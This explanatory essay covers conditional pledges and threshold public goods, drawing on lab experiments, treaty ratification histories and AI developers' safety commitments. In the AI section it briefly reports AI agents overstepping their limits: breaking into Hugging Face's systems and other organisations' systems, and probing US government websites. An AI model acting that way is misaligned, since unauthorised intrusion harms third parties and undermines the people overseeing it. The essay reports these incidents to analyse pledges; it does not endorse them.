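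### When the order is fixed

Fixing the order of moves can settle who should pay. In *Provision of Step-Level Public Goods*, Erev and Rapoport (1990) gave five players money and let each decide whether to contribute it. The group received the good if at least three did. Groups obtained the good significantly more often when players decided one after another, knowing all the earlier choices, than when they decided privately at the same time.

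If the good is worth more to each player than her contribution and the first two players refuse, the remaining three will all pay, because each knows that the group will fail without her. The first two can work this out and refuse safely. Moving in sequence therefore helps the group even when no one leads by example, and the early players may be the ones who free ride.

The second experiment fits this account. Erev and Rapoport told some players only about earlier refusals and others only about earlier contributions, and those who learned of refusals did significantly better. A refusal shows the remaining players that the group has less room for free riders, while a contribution shows that it has more. The opposite happens in Battaglini and Palfrey's model, where a period without contributions makes everyone less hopeful. In the experiment, a refusal was final, and the other players had no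 particular reason to think it meant the rest were unwilling too. A government's failure to ratify so far is much more ambiguous.

First movers can also leave too much for second movers to give. Normann and Rau (2015), in *Simultaneous and Sequential Contributions to Step-level Public Goods*, studied pairs in which each player could choose how much to give towards a threshold. Moving in sequence significantly raised both provision and payoffs, even though second movers often punished partners who had given less than half of what the good required. This punishment hurts both players if it makes the pair miss the threshold. A first mover who gives very little and counts on a rational partner to cover the rest is therefore taking a risk that the standard models leave out.

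The threshold matters to these results. When any amount buys some of the good, contributions can be lower if people give in sequence than if they give at the same time, because an early giver can commit to a small gift and leave the rest to others. Varian showed this in a 1994 model, which Gächter and colleagues later studied experimentally.

### Paying in instalments

*Giving Little by Little* (Duffy, Ochs and Vesterlund, 2007) tested two of the ideas behind the view that collective pledges are completed, though slowly. Schelling expected small instalments to build trust. Marx and Matthews found that instalments could complete a project before a known deadline only if completion brought an extra reward.

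Students in groups of three each had six chips, worth 10 cents apiece if kept. Every chip in the common fund paid each member 5 cents. In half of the sessions, a fund of 12 chips paid each member a further 10 cents. Some groups had one round to contribute and others had four.

With four rounds and the bonus, a group can fill the fund if each member contributes one chip per round and everyone stops for good when anyone skips. A student who follows this plan ends up with 90 cents. She would end up with 70 if she skipped the first round, and 85 if she skipped only the last. If students care only about their own earnings, the fund cannot fill with one round, because none of them would contribute more than two chips. It cannot fill without the bonus either, because each student would keep her last chip.

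| Rounds | Completion bonus | Groups that filled the fund | Groups with at least 10 chips | Average chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Yes | 0 of 300 | 2 of 300 | 3.0 |
| Four | Yes | 38 of 300 | 87 of 300 | 6.5 |
| One | No | 1 of 300 | 4 of 300 | 2.6 |
| Four | No | 18 of 300 | 47 of 300 | 5.2 |

Three extra rounds roughly doubled contributions, but about seven in eight groups missed the target even with the bonus. Practice did not help, and in the sessions with four rounds and the bonus, average contributions fell from 8.4 chips in the first five games to 5.0 in the last five.

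Many of the failures were near misses. With four rounds and the bonus, 49 groups finished one or two chips short. A student who supplied one missing chip would have gained 5 cents, and one who supplied two would have broken even, but students had to choose in the last round without knowing what the others would contribute. Most other groups never came close. Hidden unwillingness to pay cannot explain this, since everyone knew everyone's costs. Duffy and colleagues suggest that the students may not have reasoned back from the last round or may not have settled on one of several possible plans.

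The bonus had less effect than the theory requires. It made full funding somewhat more common, but extra rounds raised contributions by a similar amount without it. The results also only partly support Schelling's explanation. Students did respond to one another in the games with a bonus, contributing in 38 per cent of cases after the others had given something in the previous round and in 14 per cent after the others had given nothing. Duffy and colleagues then ran four-round sessions without the bonus in which nobody learned what the others had paid until the game was over. Nobody could build trust, but the average group still contributed 4.2 chips, so about 60 per cent of the increase from extra rounds appeared without any feedback.

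Duffy and colleagues suspect that part of the increase came from mistakes. A student who puts chips into the fund by accident or on impulse will do so more often when she has four opportunities, and with 10 cents at stake, such slips cost little. Feedback may still have helped. Groups that received it averaged one chip more, and four sessions of each kind are too few to detect a modest difference reliably.

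*Incremental Commitment and Reciprocity in a Real-Time Public Goods Game* (Kurzban, McCabe and colleagues, 2001) gives Schelling more support. Players could add to their contributions in small steps during the game, which protected them from giving much more than the rest of their group. One of the two experiments provided evidence that being able to commit this way can raise contributions. However, the benefit in such games usually grows with each unit contributed, unlike in a threshold game, where a group that stops halfway may get nothing.

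### Refunds and bonuses

A refund protects people who contribute to a group that falls short, so it should matter most when they can't see what others contribute. *Simultaneous versus sequential public good provision and the role of refunds* (Coats, Gronberg and Grosskopf, 2009) varied both the order of moves and the refund rule in a threshold game. A full refund clearly raised efficiency when players contributed simultaneously. Under each refund rule, though, players did better when they contributed in sequence. Seeing earlier contributions therefore helps even when a refund covers people's losses, because it can show them whether the group still needs their contribution.

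*Voting on Thresholds for Public Goods* found that coordination often failed in a one-shot game, where everyone decides once, across a range of thresholds and refund rates. Imposing a minimum project size from outside was ineffective at best and often made matters worse. A minimum gives each player a reason to contribute only if she expects the total to come near it, and if the total falls short, the group loses the smaller project it might have had. A refund returns her money but gives her no reason to expect others to contribute more.

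Tabarrok, in Marginal Revolution's *Better Crowdfunding* (2021), blames the same low expectations when good projects fail on sites such as Kickstarter. Two experiments tested refund bonuses of the kind he proposed as a remedy. In *Enhancing fundraising with refund bonuses*, each bonus was proportional to the contribution pledged, and people responded to the incentive as the theory predicted. In *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding*, Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021) offered the bonus to early contributors and found that crowdfunding succeeded more often.

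These results support the view that a better contract can prevent some failures, particularly those caused by low expectations. But Tabarrok helped to test a mechanism he invented, so independent replication would be valuable. Laboratory players can also trust the experimenter to pay the bonus, whereas signatories of a real pledge would have to trust its sponsor.

### When nobody knows the threshold

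Players in all of these experiments know how much their group must contribute, but governments that want to avoid a climate tipping point don't know how much is enough. Experimenters study such cases with the collective-risk dilemma, which Milinski and colleagues introduced in 2008. Players start with their own money, and if the group misses its target, there is some probability that they lose whatever they have left.

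*The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas* (Fernández Domingos, Ichinose and colleagues, 2026) sets out a simplified version in which each member decides once. The benefit of success, *v*, is the amount at stake multiplied by the risk of losing it. As an invented example, suppose each member has 10 at stake and contributing costs 2.5. Success is worth 9 to a member if the risk is 90 per cent, but only 2 if it is 20 per cent. At the lower risk, she would not contribute even if she were certain to be pivotal. The risk that people perceive can therefore decide the outcome before any problem of waiting or trust arises.

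An uncertain threshold lowers the chance that any one contribution is pivotal. If a group of six knows that it needs five contributions, and four members are sure to contribute, a fifth member decides the outcome. If the threshold is equally likely to be three, four or five, a fifth contribution is decisive only one time in three. At a benefit of 9, that chance is worth 3, which still covers the cost of 2.5, so five members can all be willing to contribute and the group is certain to succeed. If the threshold is equally likely to be any number from three to six, a contribution is decisive at most one time in four. That chance is worth only 2.25, so nobody contributes and the group is certain to fail.

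Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments show the same kind of sensitivity. In 2012 they examined how uncertainty about a tipping point can undermine coordination, and in 2014 they found that cooperation returns only if the uncertainty shrinks to a small range around the true threshold. According to Fernández Domingos and colleagues, the harm is particularly severe when people do not know how likely each threshold is. Battaglini and Palfrey remark that the equilibrium keeps much the same structure when nobody knows the exact threshold, but groups can still succeed far less often than when the threshold is known.

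In an experiment by Xu and Stangenberg (2025), described by Fernández Domingos and colleagues, participants in a game with an uncertain threshold could buy a private, exact report of it. More groups secured the good when this was possible, and still more did so when the others could see who had bought a report. Part of the second increase may occur because buying a report signals an interest in contributing, since someone who doesn't intend to contribute has little use for the information. Fernández Domingos and colleagues prove for their own model that the information is never worth more to an individual than the cost of contributing, because at most it saves her a wasted contribution or prompts a worthwhile one. Individuals will therefore often buy too little of it. In their simulations, groups reach the threshold at lower levels of risk when one member's purchase informs the whole group.

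### Hidden costs and open-ended games

Testing the stall requires players who do not know one another's costs. Riyanto and Roy (2017) come closer to this than most studies. They had groups of three play a threshold game repeatedly without talking. When everyone had the same endowment, players took turns providing the good, which was both fair and efficient. When endowments were private, they seldom took turns. In that case, a player who sits out a round may have too little to contribute or may be relying on the others to provide the good. Letting players choose when to move did limit miscoordination within each round.

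But in Riyanto and Roy's game, a sunk commitment never stays visible for as long as it takes somebody to follow. The same is true of the simultaneous game with private endowments that Palfrey and Rosenthal tested in 1991.

Deadlines also make the stall harder to test. Choi and colleagues' students knew that the third period was the last, and many waited for it. An experimenter can avoid this by ending the game after each round with a small fixed probability, so that another round is always possible but waiting is still risky. If she also assigns hidden costs and allows frequent moves, she can measure the share of groups that have enough willing members but never start. That share was about three in ten in the three-member example.

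Even a clear result may not apply beyond the students who produced it. In Choi and colleagues' chain, exactly two students contributed in 65 per cent of the games at Princeton and 49 per cent at Berkeley, under the same rules and for the same money. If two American universities can differ by that much, the success rate for a dollar prize poorly predicts how often governments or companies will succeed. The ways people respond to the rules are more likely to generalize. Both groups of students did more to complete the good when they could see that the others had started, and held back more when someone else might finish it.

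## What treaties and compacts with a minimum membership show

Governments were making conditional pledges long before economists modelled them. A minimum-participation clause delays a treaty's entry into force until a stated number or share of parties has ratified. A state that ratifies early is not bound by the treaty's main obligations until then, although under international law it should not defeat the treaty's purpose. If too few others ratify, the state has therefore not sunk its contribution, unlike a volunteer who has already given up an afternoon.

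Ratifying still takes parliamentary time and can also involve money. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* records that Colombia and Guatemala each declared, when ratifying, that they would owe no payments until the treaty took effect. In the three-member group, a signing cost of only a tenth of the benefit brought back a weaker form of the stall.

| Agreement | Minimum membership | Time from opening to meeting it |
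|---|---|---|
| Kyoto Protocol | 55 parties, with 55% of industrialised countries' 1990 carbon dioxide emissions | 6 years 8 months |
| Paris Agreement | 55 parties, with 55% of global greenhouse gas emissions | 5½ months |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | All of 44 named states | Not met after 30 years; nine missing |
| National Popular Vote Interstate Compact | States with 270 of 538 electoral votes | Not met after about 20 years; 48 votes missing |

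An agreement that has not taken effect may have stalled, with enough governments willing to join but none willing to go first, or it may merely be slow. It may also be blocked because a government whose membership the clause requires is refusing to join, however many others are willing. The number of ratifications seldom shows which of these is happening, so it is more useful to know which governments have not joined and what would change their minds.

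### Kyoto and the price of the last signature

The Kyoto Protocol, which set emission limits for industrialised countries, opened for signature on 16 March 1998. The ratification dates in the UN Treaty Collection's *Kyoto Protocol to the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change* show that the required number of ratifications was easier to reach than the required share of emissions. Iceland became the 55th state to ratify on 23 May 2002. In the table of 1990 emissions that the UNFCCC published for this purpose, the industrialised countries among those 55 accounted for 2.5 per cent of the total. The share rose to 36 per cent twelve days later, after Japan and all fifteen members of the European Union had ratified, and to 44 per cent by the end of the year.

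The slow start was probably a wait for the protocol's detailed rules rather than a stall. Governments did not finish those rules until November 2001, and the United Nations, in its legal history of the protocol, credits the rules with the ratifications that followed. Until then, a government could reasonably wait to find out what it would be agreeing to. The political scientists McLean and Stone find that European countries ratified together and offered most of the other participants incentives, such as membership of the European Union. All fifteen EU members ratified on the same day, so none had to wonder whether the others would follow.

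No single country could block the protocol at first. The clause allowed countries with up to 45 per cent of the emissions to stay out, and the largest emitter, the United States, had 36.1 per cent. But once the United States and Australia refused to ratify, the remaining countries had 61.8 per cent between them and could spare only 6.8. Russia (17.4 per cent), Japan (8.5) and Germany (7.4) each had more than that, so the protocol needed all three. Germany and Japan had ratified by June 2002. Sixteen more states ratified between July 2003 and Russia's decision in November 2004, but the ratifiers' share of emissions stayed at 44.4 per cent.

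Russia had no reason to fear ratifying in vain, since its own ratification would bring the protocol into force. It also could not expect the United States to supply the missing share instead. Its delay looks like bargaining. According to Bellona, an environmental group, President Putin agreed in May 2004 to secure ratification in return for European support for Russia's membership of the World Trade Organization. In its statement on ratifying, Russia noted that the protocol could take effect only if Russia joined, and warned of serious consequences for its economy. The warning is weak evidence of a high cost, because a government that is bargaining has reason to exaggerate. Russia's target required it only to hold emissions at their 1990 level.

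Russia's ratification arrived on 18 November 2004 and started the 90-day countdown to the protocol's entry into force, as the climate secretariat announced in Scoop's *Kyoto Protocol to enter into force 16 February 05* (2004). It added that Australia and the United States did not plan to ratify. Australia did so in December 2007, days after a new government took office. Battaglini and Palfrey's model assumes that a member's cost never changes, but in practice an election can replace a government that would never join with one that will. An election can also bring in a government that opposes membership, and Kyoto's members could leave, as Canada gave notice of doing in 2011.

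### Why Paris was faster

The Paris Agreement opened for signature on 22 April 2016, and 175 parties signed that day. Observers expected it to take effect no sooner than 2017, according to Exchange Monitor's *Paris Agreement Enters Force*, but the United States and China joined in September. The UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement* status page gives 5 October 2016 as the date the agreement met its threshold. It took effect thirty days later and now has 194 of a possible 198 parties.

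Both agreements required 55 parties and 55 per cent of emissions, but Paris counted the whole world's emissions, so China and India could help to meet the threshold. No country emits 45 per cent of the world total, and once the two largest emitters had joined, no other country could block the agreement alone, the way Russia could have blocked Kyoto. Paris also imposed weaker obligations, since each party sets its own emissions target, whereas Kyoto set legally binding targets for industrialised countries.

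The American and Chinese decision brought the threshold much closer, but it doesn't establish that early movers bring others along. Many of the 175 governments that had signed months earlier may have intended to ratify anyway. To show that the two large emitters persuaded the rest, one would need to find governments that had planned to stay out and changed their plans in September.

### What an ordinary delay looks like

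Countries took 810 days on average to ratify the 1992 climate convention. Fredriksson and Gaston (2000), in *Ratification of the 1992 Climate Change Convention*, studied which countries took longest. They used a hazard model, which estimates how likely a country that has not yet ratified is to do so in the next interval. Countries with large carbon dioxide emissions and those with civil liberties were more likely to ratify in a given interval.

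Large emitters ratified sooner, even though they would seem to have the most to lose. Fredriksson and Gaston explain this by political pressure, which was greatest on the large polluters. If so, waiting hurt them, as it hurts the firms in Bulow and Klemperer's contests, which always end. But such pressure has limits. The convention set no binding emission targets, and the largest emitter stayed out of Kyoto, which did.

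A two-year pause in ratifications is therefore weak evidence of a stall, much weaker than a thirty-year pause, and is not enough reason for supporters to abandon a treaty.

### The test ban and its nine missing states

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions, opened for signature in September 1996. It takes effect 180 days after 44 named states have ratified it. Reaching Critical Will's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)* explains that these are the members of the Conference on Disarmament that had nuclear power or research reactors. The treaty requires their ratification because a test ban is worth much less to its members if states able to build nuclear weapons remain free to test them.

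Tonga became the 179th state to ratify the CTBT in July 2026, according to *Tonga ratifies CTBT completing treaty universalisation* (2026), published by the treaty's own organisation, CTBTO. But the treaty still lacks nine of the 44 states that must ratify before it takes effect. Islands Business' *Tonga ratifies global nuclear test ban treaty in Pacific milestone* names them as China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. The most recent of the 44 to ratify was Indonesia, in February 2012. More than twenty states outside the 44 have ratified since then, but Russia revoked its ratification in 2023, so the treaty is further from taking effect than it was in 2012.

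Even if each of the 44 countries had a 95 per cent chance of ratifying, independently of the others, all 44 would do so only about one time in ten. Some of the nine have also raised objections that ratification by the other eight would not remove. When China signed in 1996, it supported a ban in principle but insisted on keeping its weapons reliable until every country had given up nuclear weapons. Iran objected that the treaty left open other ways of developing nuclear weapons and placed Israel in the same regional group as Iran.

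The nine cases may not all be alike, however. A government might be unwilling to ratify before a rival does but willing to do so afterwards, so there could be a stall among the nine as well as several vetoes. The best test would be for one of them to ratify. If the United States ratified and China and then India followed, that would show the three had been waiting for one another. If nobody followed, the veto explanation would be much stronger. Moves in the other direction are informative too. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, warned in The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) that any resumption of testing could prompt others to test in return.

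The treaty also departs from the threshold model by providing some of its benefits before it enters into force, which may prolong the wait. Its monitoring network already has 307 of a planned 337 facilities in operation. The nine benefit from the network's detection of tests without having ratified, so they would gain less than the treaty's full value from entry into force.

### The popular vote compact

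American presidential candidates need 270 of 538 electoral votes to win, and most states give all their votes to the candidate who wins the state. Under the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, member states promise to give their votes to the winner of the national popular vote instead. According to Ballotpedia's *National Popular Vote Interstate Compact*, the promise takes effect only when states with at least 270 votes have joined, which is enough for the members to decide the election whatever other states do.

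Lopez (2026) reports in *Virginia joins a national effort* that Virginia's governor signed the compact into law in April 2026. That brought the total to 222 electoral votes from eighteen states and the District of Columbia, according to National Popular Vote's status page, *One Plausible Path to Getting the Additional 48 Electoral Votes*. The compact must reach 270 by 20 July 2028 to govern that year's election.

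The National Popular Vote compact has grown slowly but has not stopped. MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, put its total at 196 electoral votes in 2019 and 209 in 2024. At the average pace since 2019, the remaining 48 votes would take about thirteen years. That may be too optimistic, because the most willing states join first. Most members lean Democratic, and legislators elsewhere may believe that the change would hurt their party. Those legislators see more harm than benefit in joining, so reassurance about what other states will do would not persuade them.

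The organisation behind the compact lists six especially promising states: Arizona, Michigan, Nevada, New Hampshire, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin. Together they have 65 electoral votes, 17 more than the compact still needs. Pennsylvania has 19, so the compact cannot take effect without it unless a state outside this list joins, even though the compact's text doesn't name Pennsylvania. So far, Pennsylvania has only held an informational hearing, in 2025.

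This is a third way for a member to gain a veto. The test ban's drafters named their indispensable members, and Russia became indispensable when others refused. Pennsylvania may become indispensable because the easier states have already joined. A slow process can therefore give a member a veto without any change in the rules, and we cannot tell when this happens from the number of votes still missing.

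It is hard to say that the compact has stalled, because its progress also depends on who wins elections. Nevada's legislature passed it in 2019, but the governor vetoed it. Good evidence of a stall would be several states leaving the bill alone because 270 electoral votes seemed out of reach, even though supporters controlled both the legislature and the governorship. If such states instead passed it as soon as they could, the delay would be due to a shortage of willing governments.

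### Treaties that nobody can enforce

The clause determines when a treaty starts, but it doesn't keep members from leaving. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, starts from the fact that no outside authority can compel countries to comply. A treaty can therefore last only if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

An example with invented figures shows how restrictive this is. Each of a hundred countries can cut its emissions by one unit. A cut costs the country making it 2.5 and is worth 1 to every country, including that one, so no country cuts alone. Two countries acting for their joint benefit would gain only 2 from each cut, so they do not cut either. Three would gain 3, so they go ahead, and each nets 0.5. If one of the three left, the other two would stop cutting, and the country that left would lose its 0.5. A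 fourth country would net 1.5 by joining, but it already gets 3 by staying out. The treaty therefore has three members, although every country would net 97.5 if all hundred cut.

If a cut costs 59.5 instead, the same reasoning gives a treaty with 60 members, but universal cuts would then bring each country only 40.5. In this example, treaties attract more members when there is less to gain from cooperation. Barrett's own two models, one of which lets countries interact repeatedly, imply that such treaties can do little to improve matters when many countries share the resource. *Self-Enforcing Environmental Agreements and International Trade* reports that the basic model allows at most three signatories if emissions must stay above zero. Adding trade can make treaties significantly larger, but not correspondingly more effective.

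Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Co-operation*, finds that the size of the largest group able to sustain full cooperation depends on the problem. For some problems even three countries are too many, but for others 200 can sustain it.

A minimum-participation clause can enlarge the treaty. Suppose the hundred countries, with a cost of 2.5 again, agree that nobody has to cut until 60 have joined. Each of the 60 then nets 57.5. If one refused, the treaty would not start, and even if three countries then formed the small treaty, the one that refused would get at most 3. Every signatory is pivotal, so none wants to drop out. *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Treaties* (Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice, 2009) models countries that choose the minimum themselves before deciding whether to sign. It finds that they choose a binding minimum and that only some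 of them then join. Even a country that intends to stay out can favour a high minimum, because it will benefit from the others' cuts.

The threat not to start is as hard to keep here as in the three-member group, since 59 signatories would each still net 56.5 by waiving the clause. A treaty makes the clause somewhat harder to waive, because changing the text means renegotiating it. When the United States refused to ratify Kyoto, the protocol's supporters kept the 55 per cent requirement and agreed to Russia's terms. This suggests that such clauses can be credible, but also that their credibility benefits whoever signs last.

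### Wide or deep

Negotiators who want more members can ask less of each. Kyoto's clause required 55 parties to ratify, but when the protocol took effect, only 30 of its 128 parties, all industrialised countries, had binding limits. Those limits also varied. The European Union had to cut its emissions by 8 per cent, while Iceland could increase its emissions by 10 per cent.

Weakening an agreement attracts more members only if costs fall proportionally more than the benefit, as they do when the last part of a cut is the most expensive. If an agreement is half as ambitious and its benefit and costs both fall by half, everyone makes the same choice as before.

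In the three-member group with an open list of conditional pledges, half of all groups succeed. Suppose a weaker agreement halves the benefit to 0.25 but cuts every cost to a quarter. All three members are now willing, so every group succeeds. The average benefit per member, before costs and delay, is still 0.25 under both agreements, because the stronger one delivers 0.5 half of the time. The weaker agreement costs its members less, but it provides no more benefit on average even though it always enters into force. Similarly, how quickly the Paris Agreement entered into force is poor evidence of how much it has reduced emissions.

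### The treaties that never opened for signature

The treaty record also omits many failures, because negotiators who conclude that too few governments will join usually drop the proposal or weaken it before anyone can sign. Drafters choose the minimum membership as well, and they can set it at a level they expect to reach. A high rate of entry into force would therefore partly reflect their judgement about what to propose. It would be weak evidence about a goal whose threshold is set by nature or by rivals, as it might be for an agreement on AI.

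Margetts and colleagues studied British petitions on a government site that recorded even those nobody else supported, and about 95 per cent fell short of 500 signatures. Treaties probably fail less often, because proposing a petition is much easier than drafting a treaty. Researchers cannot calculate the failure rate for treaties from ratification tables, which omit proposals that failed in negotiation. To estimate it, they would have to start with the proposals that governments put forward and follow each one, including those that were never drafted.

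## What AI developers have pledged, and who followed

Developers of advanced AI have been making public safety promises since 2023, some alone and some together. None of the promises described here had a minimum-participation clause, so each signature took effect immediately, and nobody announced how many signatures would count as success. These promises therefore could not stall in the sense used so far, but a company could still break its promise, keep only part of it, or rewrite it before it became hard to keep.

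| Date | Step | Who took it | What it cost at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Promise to publish safety policies, and to halt if risks prove unmanageable | 16 companies at Seoul, later 20 | The work of writing a policy |
| February 2026 | Removal of a pledge to pause | Anthropic | Some credibility |
| July 2026 | Request that the US government help to develop ways of slowing AI | 1,171 employees | Almost nothing |
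| 12 September 2026 | Promise to admit outside evaluators | Anthropic, then OpenAI | Nothing until the evaluators arrive |
| 29 September 2026 | White House Accord on controls and audits | Six companies | Little until the audits begin |
| 15 October 2026 | Access for a team of outside evaluators | Anthropic | Some control over what outsiders see and publish |
| 16 November 2026 | Agreements with four outside assessors | OpenAI | The same, within narrower limits |

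The last column is a judgement, since companies rarely put figures on such costs.

### The Seoul promises

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, proposed in 2023 that developers publish safety policies, and Anthropic adopted the first one that September. In such a policy, a company names in advance the abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as helping a novice build a biological weapon, and says what it will do if its tests find them. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish such policies. They included Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, according to ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety*. Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, said the companies had also committed not to develop or deploy models whose risks they could not sufficiently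 mitigate.

A company can write a policy without changing anything else it does. It could lose its place in the market by halting development, but it would have to halt only if a dangerous ability appeared before the safeguards were ready.

Four more companies joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) records that twelve companies had published policies by December 2025, nineteen months after the summit. Three in five signatories had therefore taken the easier step of publishing a policy, and Zhipu AI was not among them. Only eight of the twelve policies set conditions for halting development, the step Donelan had stressed. Amazon and xAI said when they would hold back a release but not when they would halt development, and the Canadian developer Cohere did neither.

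METR's original comparison, in August 2024, covered three policies. Some of the later policies would probably have appeared even without an early example such as Anthropic's, because the Seoul promise gave companies a separate reason to publish, and the law later gave some of them another. California's Senate Bill 53, which METR quotes, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it.

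### How the promise to halt weakened

Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to stop developing a model if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February, dropped that commitment. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause development if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

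Anthropic made the original pledge without waiting to see what its rivals would do. It could still avoid pausing alone, because it had promised a future pause and could withdraw the promise before then. For the same reason, the pledge gave rivals little assurance that it would pause.

As Semafor describes it, Anthropic's new condition for pausing depends on how far behind its competitors are, not on what they have promised, so it is not a conditional pledge. A rival that wanted Anthropic to pause would have to fall behind, which no company is likely to do on purpose.

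In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI and grades developers on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had each weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause near specified danger thresholds. The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*.

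All four are among the eight companies that METR counted as having conditions for halting development. They also build some of the most capable models, so their retreat matters more than their number alone would indicate. As with Kyoto, the number of participants is a poor guide to how much of the problem they account for.

Axios notes that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action and that several of its seven reviewers share its concerns. That is a good reason to be cautious about the grades, which ranged from a C+ for Anthropic to failing marks for xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. The finding on pauses is less affected, because anyone can compare a company's old policy with its new one. But "weakened" can mean anything from a looser condition to a much bigger retreat, and the finding doesn't show whether one company's change prompted the next or all four responded to the same competition.

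California's law may even encourage weaker promises. A company that must comply with whatever it publishes runs less legal risk if it publishes less.

### What the employees signed

The same month, employees of the leading AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which now has 1,171 signatories. They warn that companies may soon automate AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to slow that process deliberately.

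The statement does not commit any company to anything. Its signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, but the comments published with it are personal and may not represent their employers' views. Signing carried little risk for them, particularly once so many colleagues had signed.

Rivals can still learn something about one another from the statement. According to it, each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. A researcher at OpenAI who suspected only her colleagues worried about this can now see more than a thousand names from competing firms. John Schulman, chief scientist of the developer Thinking Machines, gave this as a reason for signing and wrote that the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. But employees who want a coordinated slowdown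 may not control their companies' decisions, and the people who do may want one only on terms their rivals would refuse.

*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others met officials at the White House in the first week of August. The meeting produced a voluntary framework for government review of advanced models. The government kept the rules private, so outsiders cannot check whether companies follow them.

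### Pauses that followed accidents

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. Several pauses in training followed. OpenAI suspended some of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its account, *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations' systems during tests, wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. In September the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had again paused training of its latest models, after its agents probed US government websites.

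A pause in training leaves expensive computers idle or doing less valuable work, and it gives competitors time to catch up, so these two companies gave up much more than anyone who signed a statement. But each paused in response to failures in its own systems and decided for itself when to resume, and neither made its pause depend on a rival's.

The pauses are good evidence that a developer can withstand stopping some of its training for a few weeks, but weak evidence about a joint slowdown, in which a company would have to stop when its own systems had given it no immediate reason to.

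### Amodei's offer and the replies

On 12 September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that asked developers to admit outside evaluators, coordinate with one another, and support agreements between governments. Anthropic acted alone only on the first of these. It promised evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops, according to *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times. Amodei described Anthropic as "unilaterally committing" to this, so the promise did not depend on what other developers did.

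Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it a great idea and said that OpenAI would do the same. This first matching promise came on the day the essay appeared. He added that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law before addressing safety.

Other executives were encouraging but less definite. Elon Musk of xAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also posted about the idea. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a public letter organised by an industry group, the AI Evaluator Forum, counts their posts, along with Amodei's and Altman's, as calls for embedded evaluators. Some later accounts do not distinguish between calling for such evaluators and promising to host them. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, for example, reports that chief executives of frontier companies "have committed to hosting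 embedded assessments", although only Amodei and Altman are on record as promising this for their own companies.

In the Los Angeles Times, Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, attacked the plan for coordination, arguing that a few powerful companies in one country should not write the rules for everyone. He did not discuss there whether Cohere would admit evaluators.

OpenAI might have announced something similar that autumn without Amodei's essay, because it was still dealing with the consequences of the Hugging Face attack and had worked with outside evaluators for years. Altman's quick reply therefore may not be a case of an early mover bringing a rival along, although it looks like one. The essay's clearest effect was on the wording, because "employee-like access" gave the public a standard for judging what OpenAI did next.

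But the standard was vague, and evaluators quickly tried to make it more precise. More than a hundred people signed the forum's letter of 18 September, which called for evaluators to control what they write, have no other significant business with the company, and receive no payment that depends on their findings. GovAI, a research organisation, recommended continuous assessments with detailed reports at least every three months. Apollo Research, an evaluator that later took part in OpenAI's programme, warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that such assessments might achieve little if companies gave evaluators too little access or ignored what they found.

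### One accord with two names

On 29 September Donald Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an agreement at the White House. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* and Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* call it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Other reports call it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

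Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* gives the document's full title as "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Both parts of the title refer to the same one-page document, which should be counted as one pledge.

The Accord asks each company for four things:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into other systems
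- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board to oversee the controls and see that the company fixes any problems

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding". It does not name a common auditor or prescribe a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and the text allows for the possibility that its measures will become law.

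The Accord asks for less than Amodei had promised. A company can satisfy the third item by hiring an outside auditor and showing it a selection of documents, without giving anybody an office or a badge. A signatory could also keep the whole agreement without slowing down, because none of the four items limits how fast a company may develop its models or specifies when it must stop.

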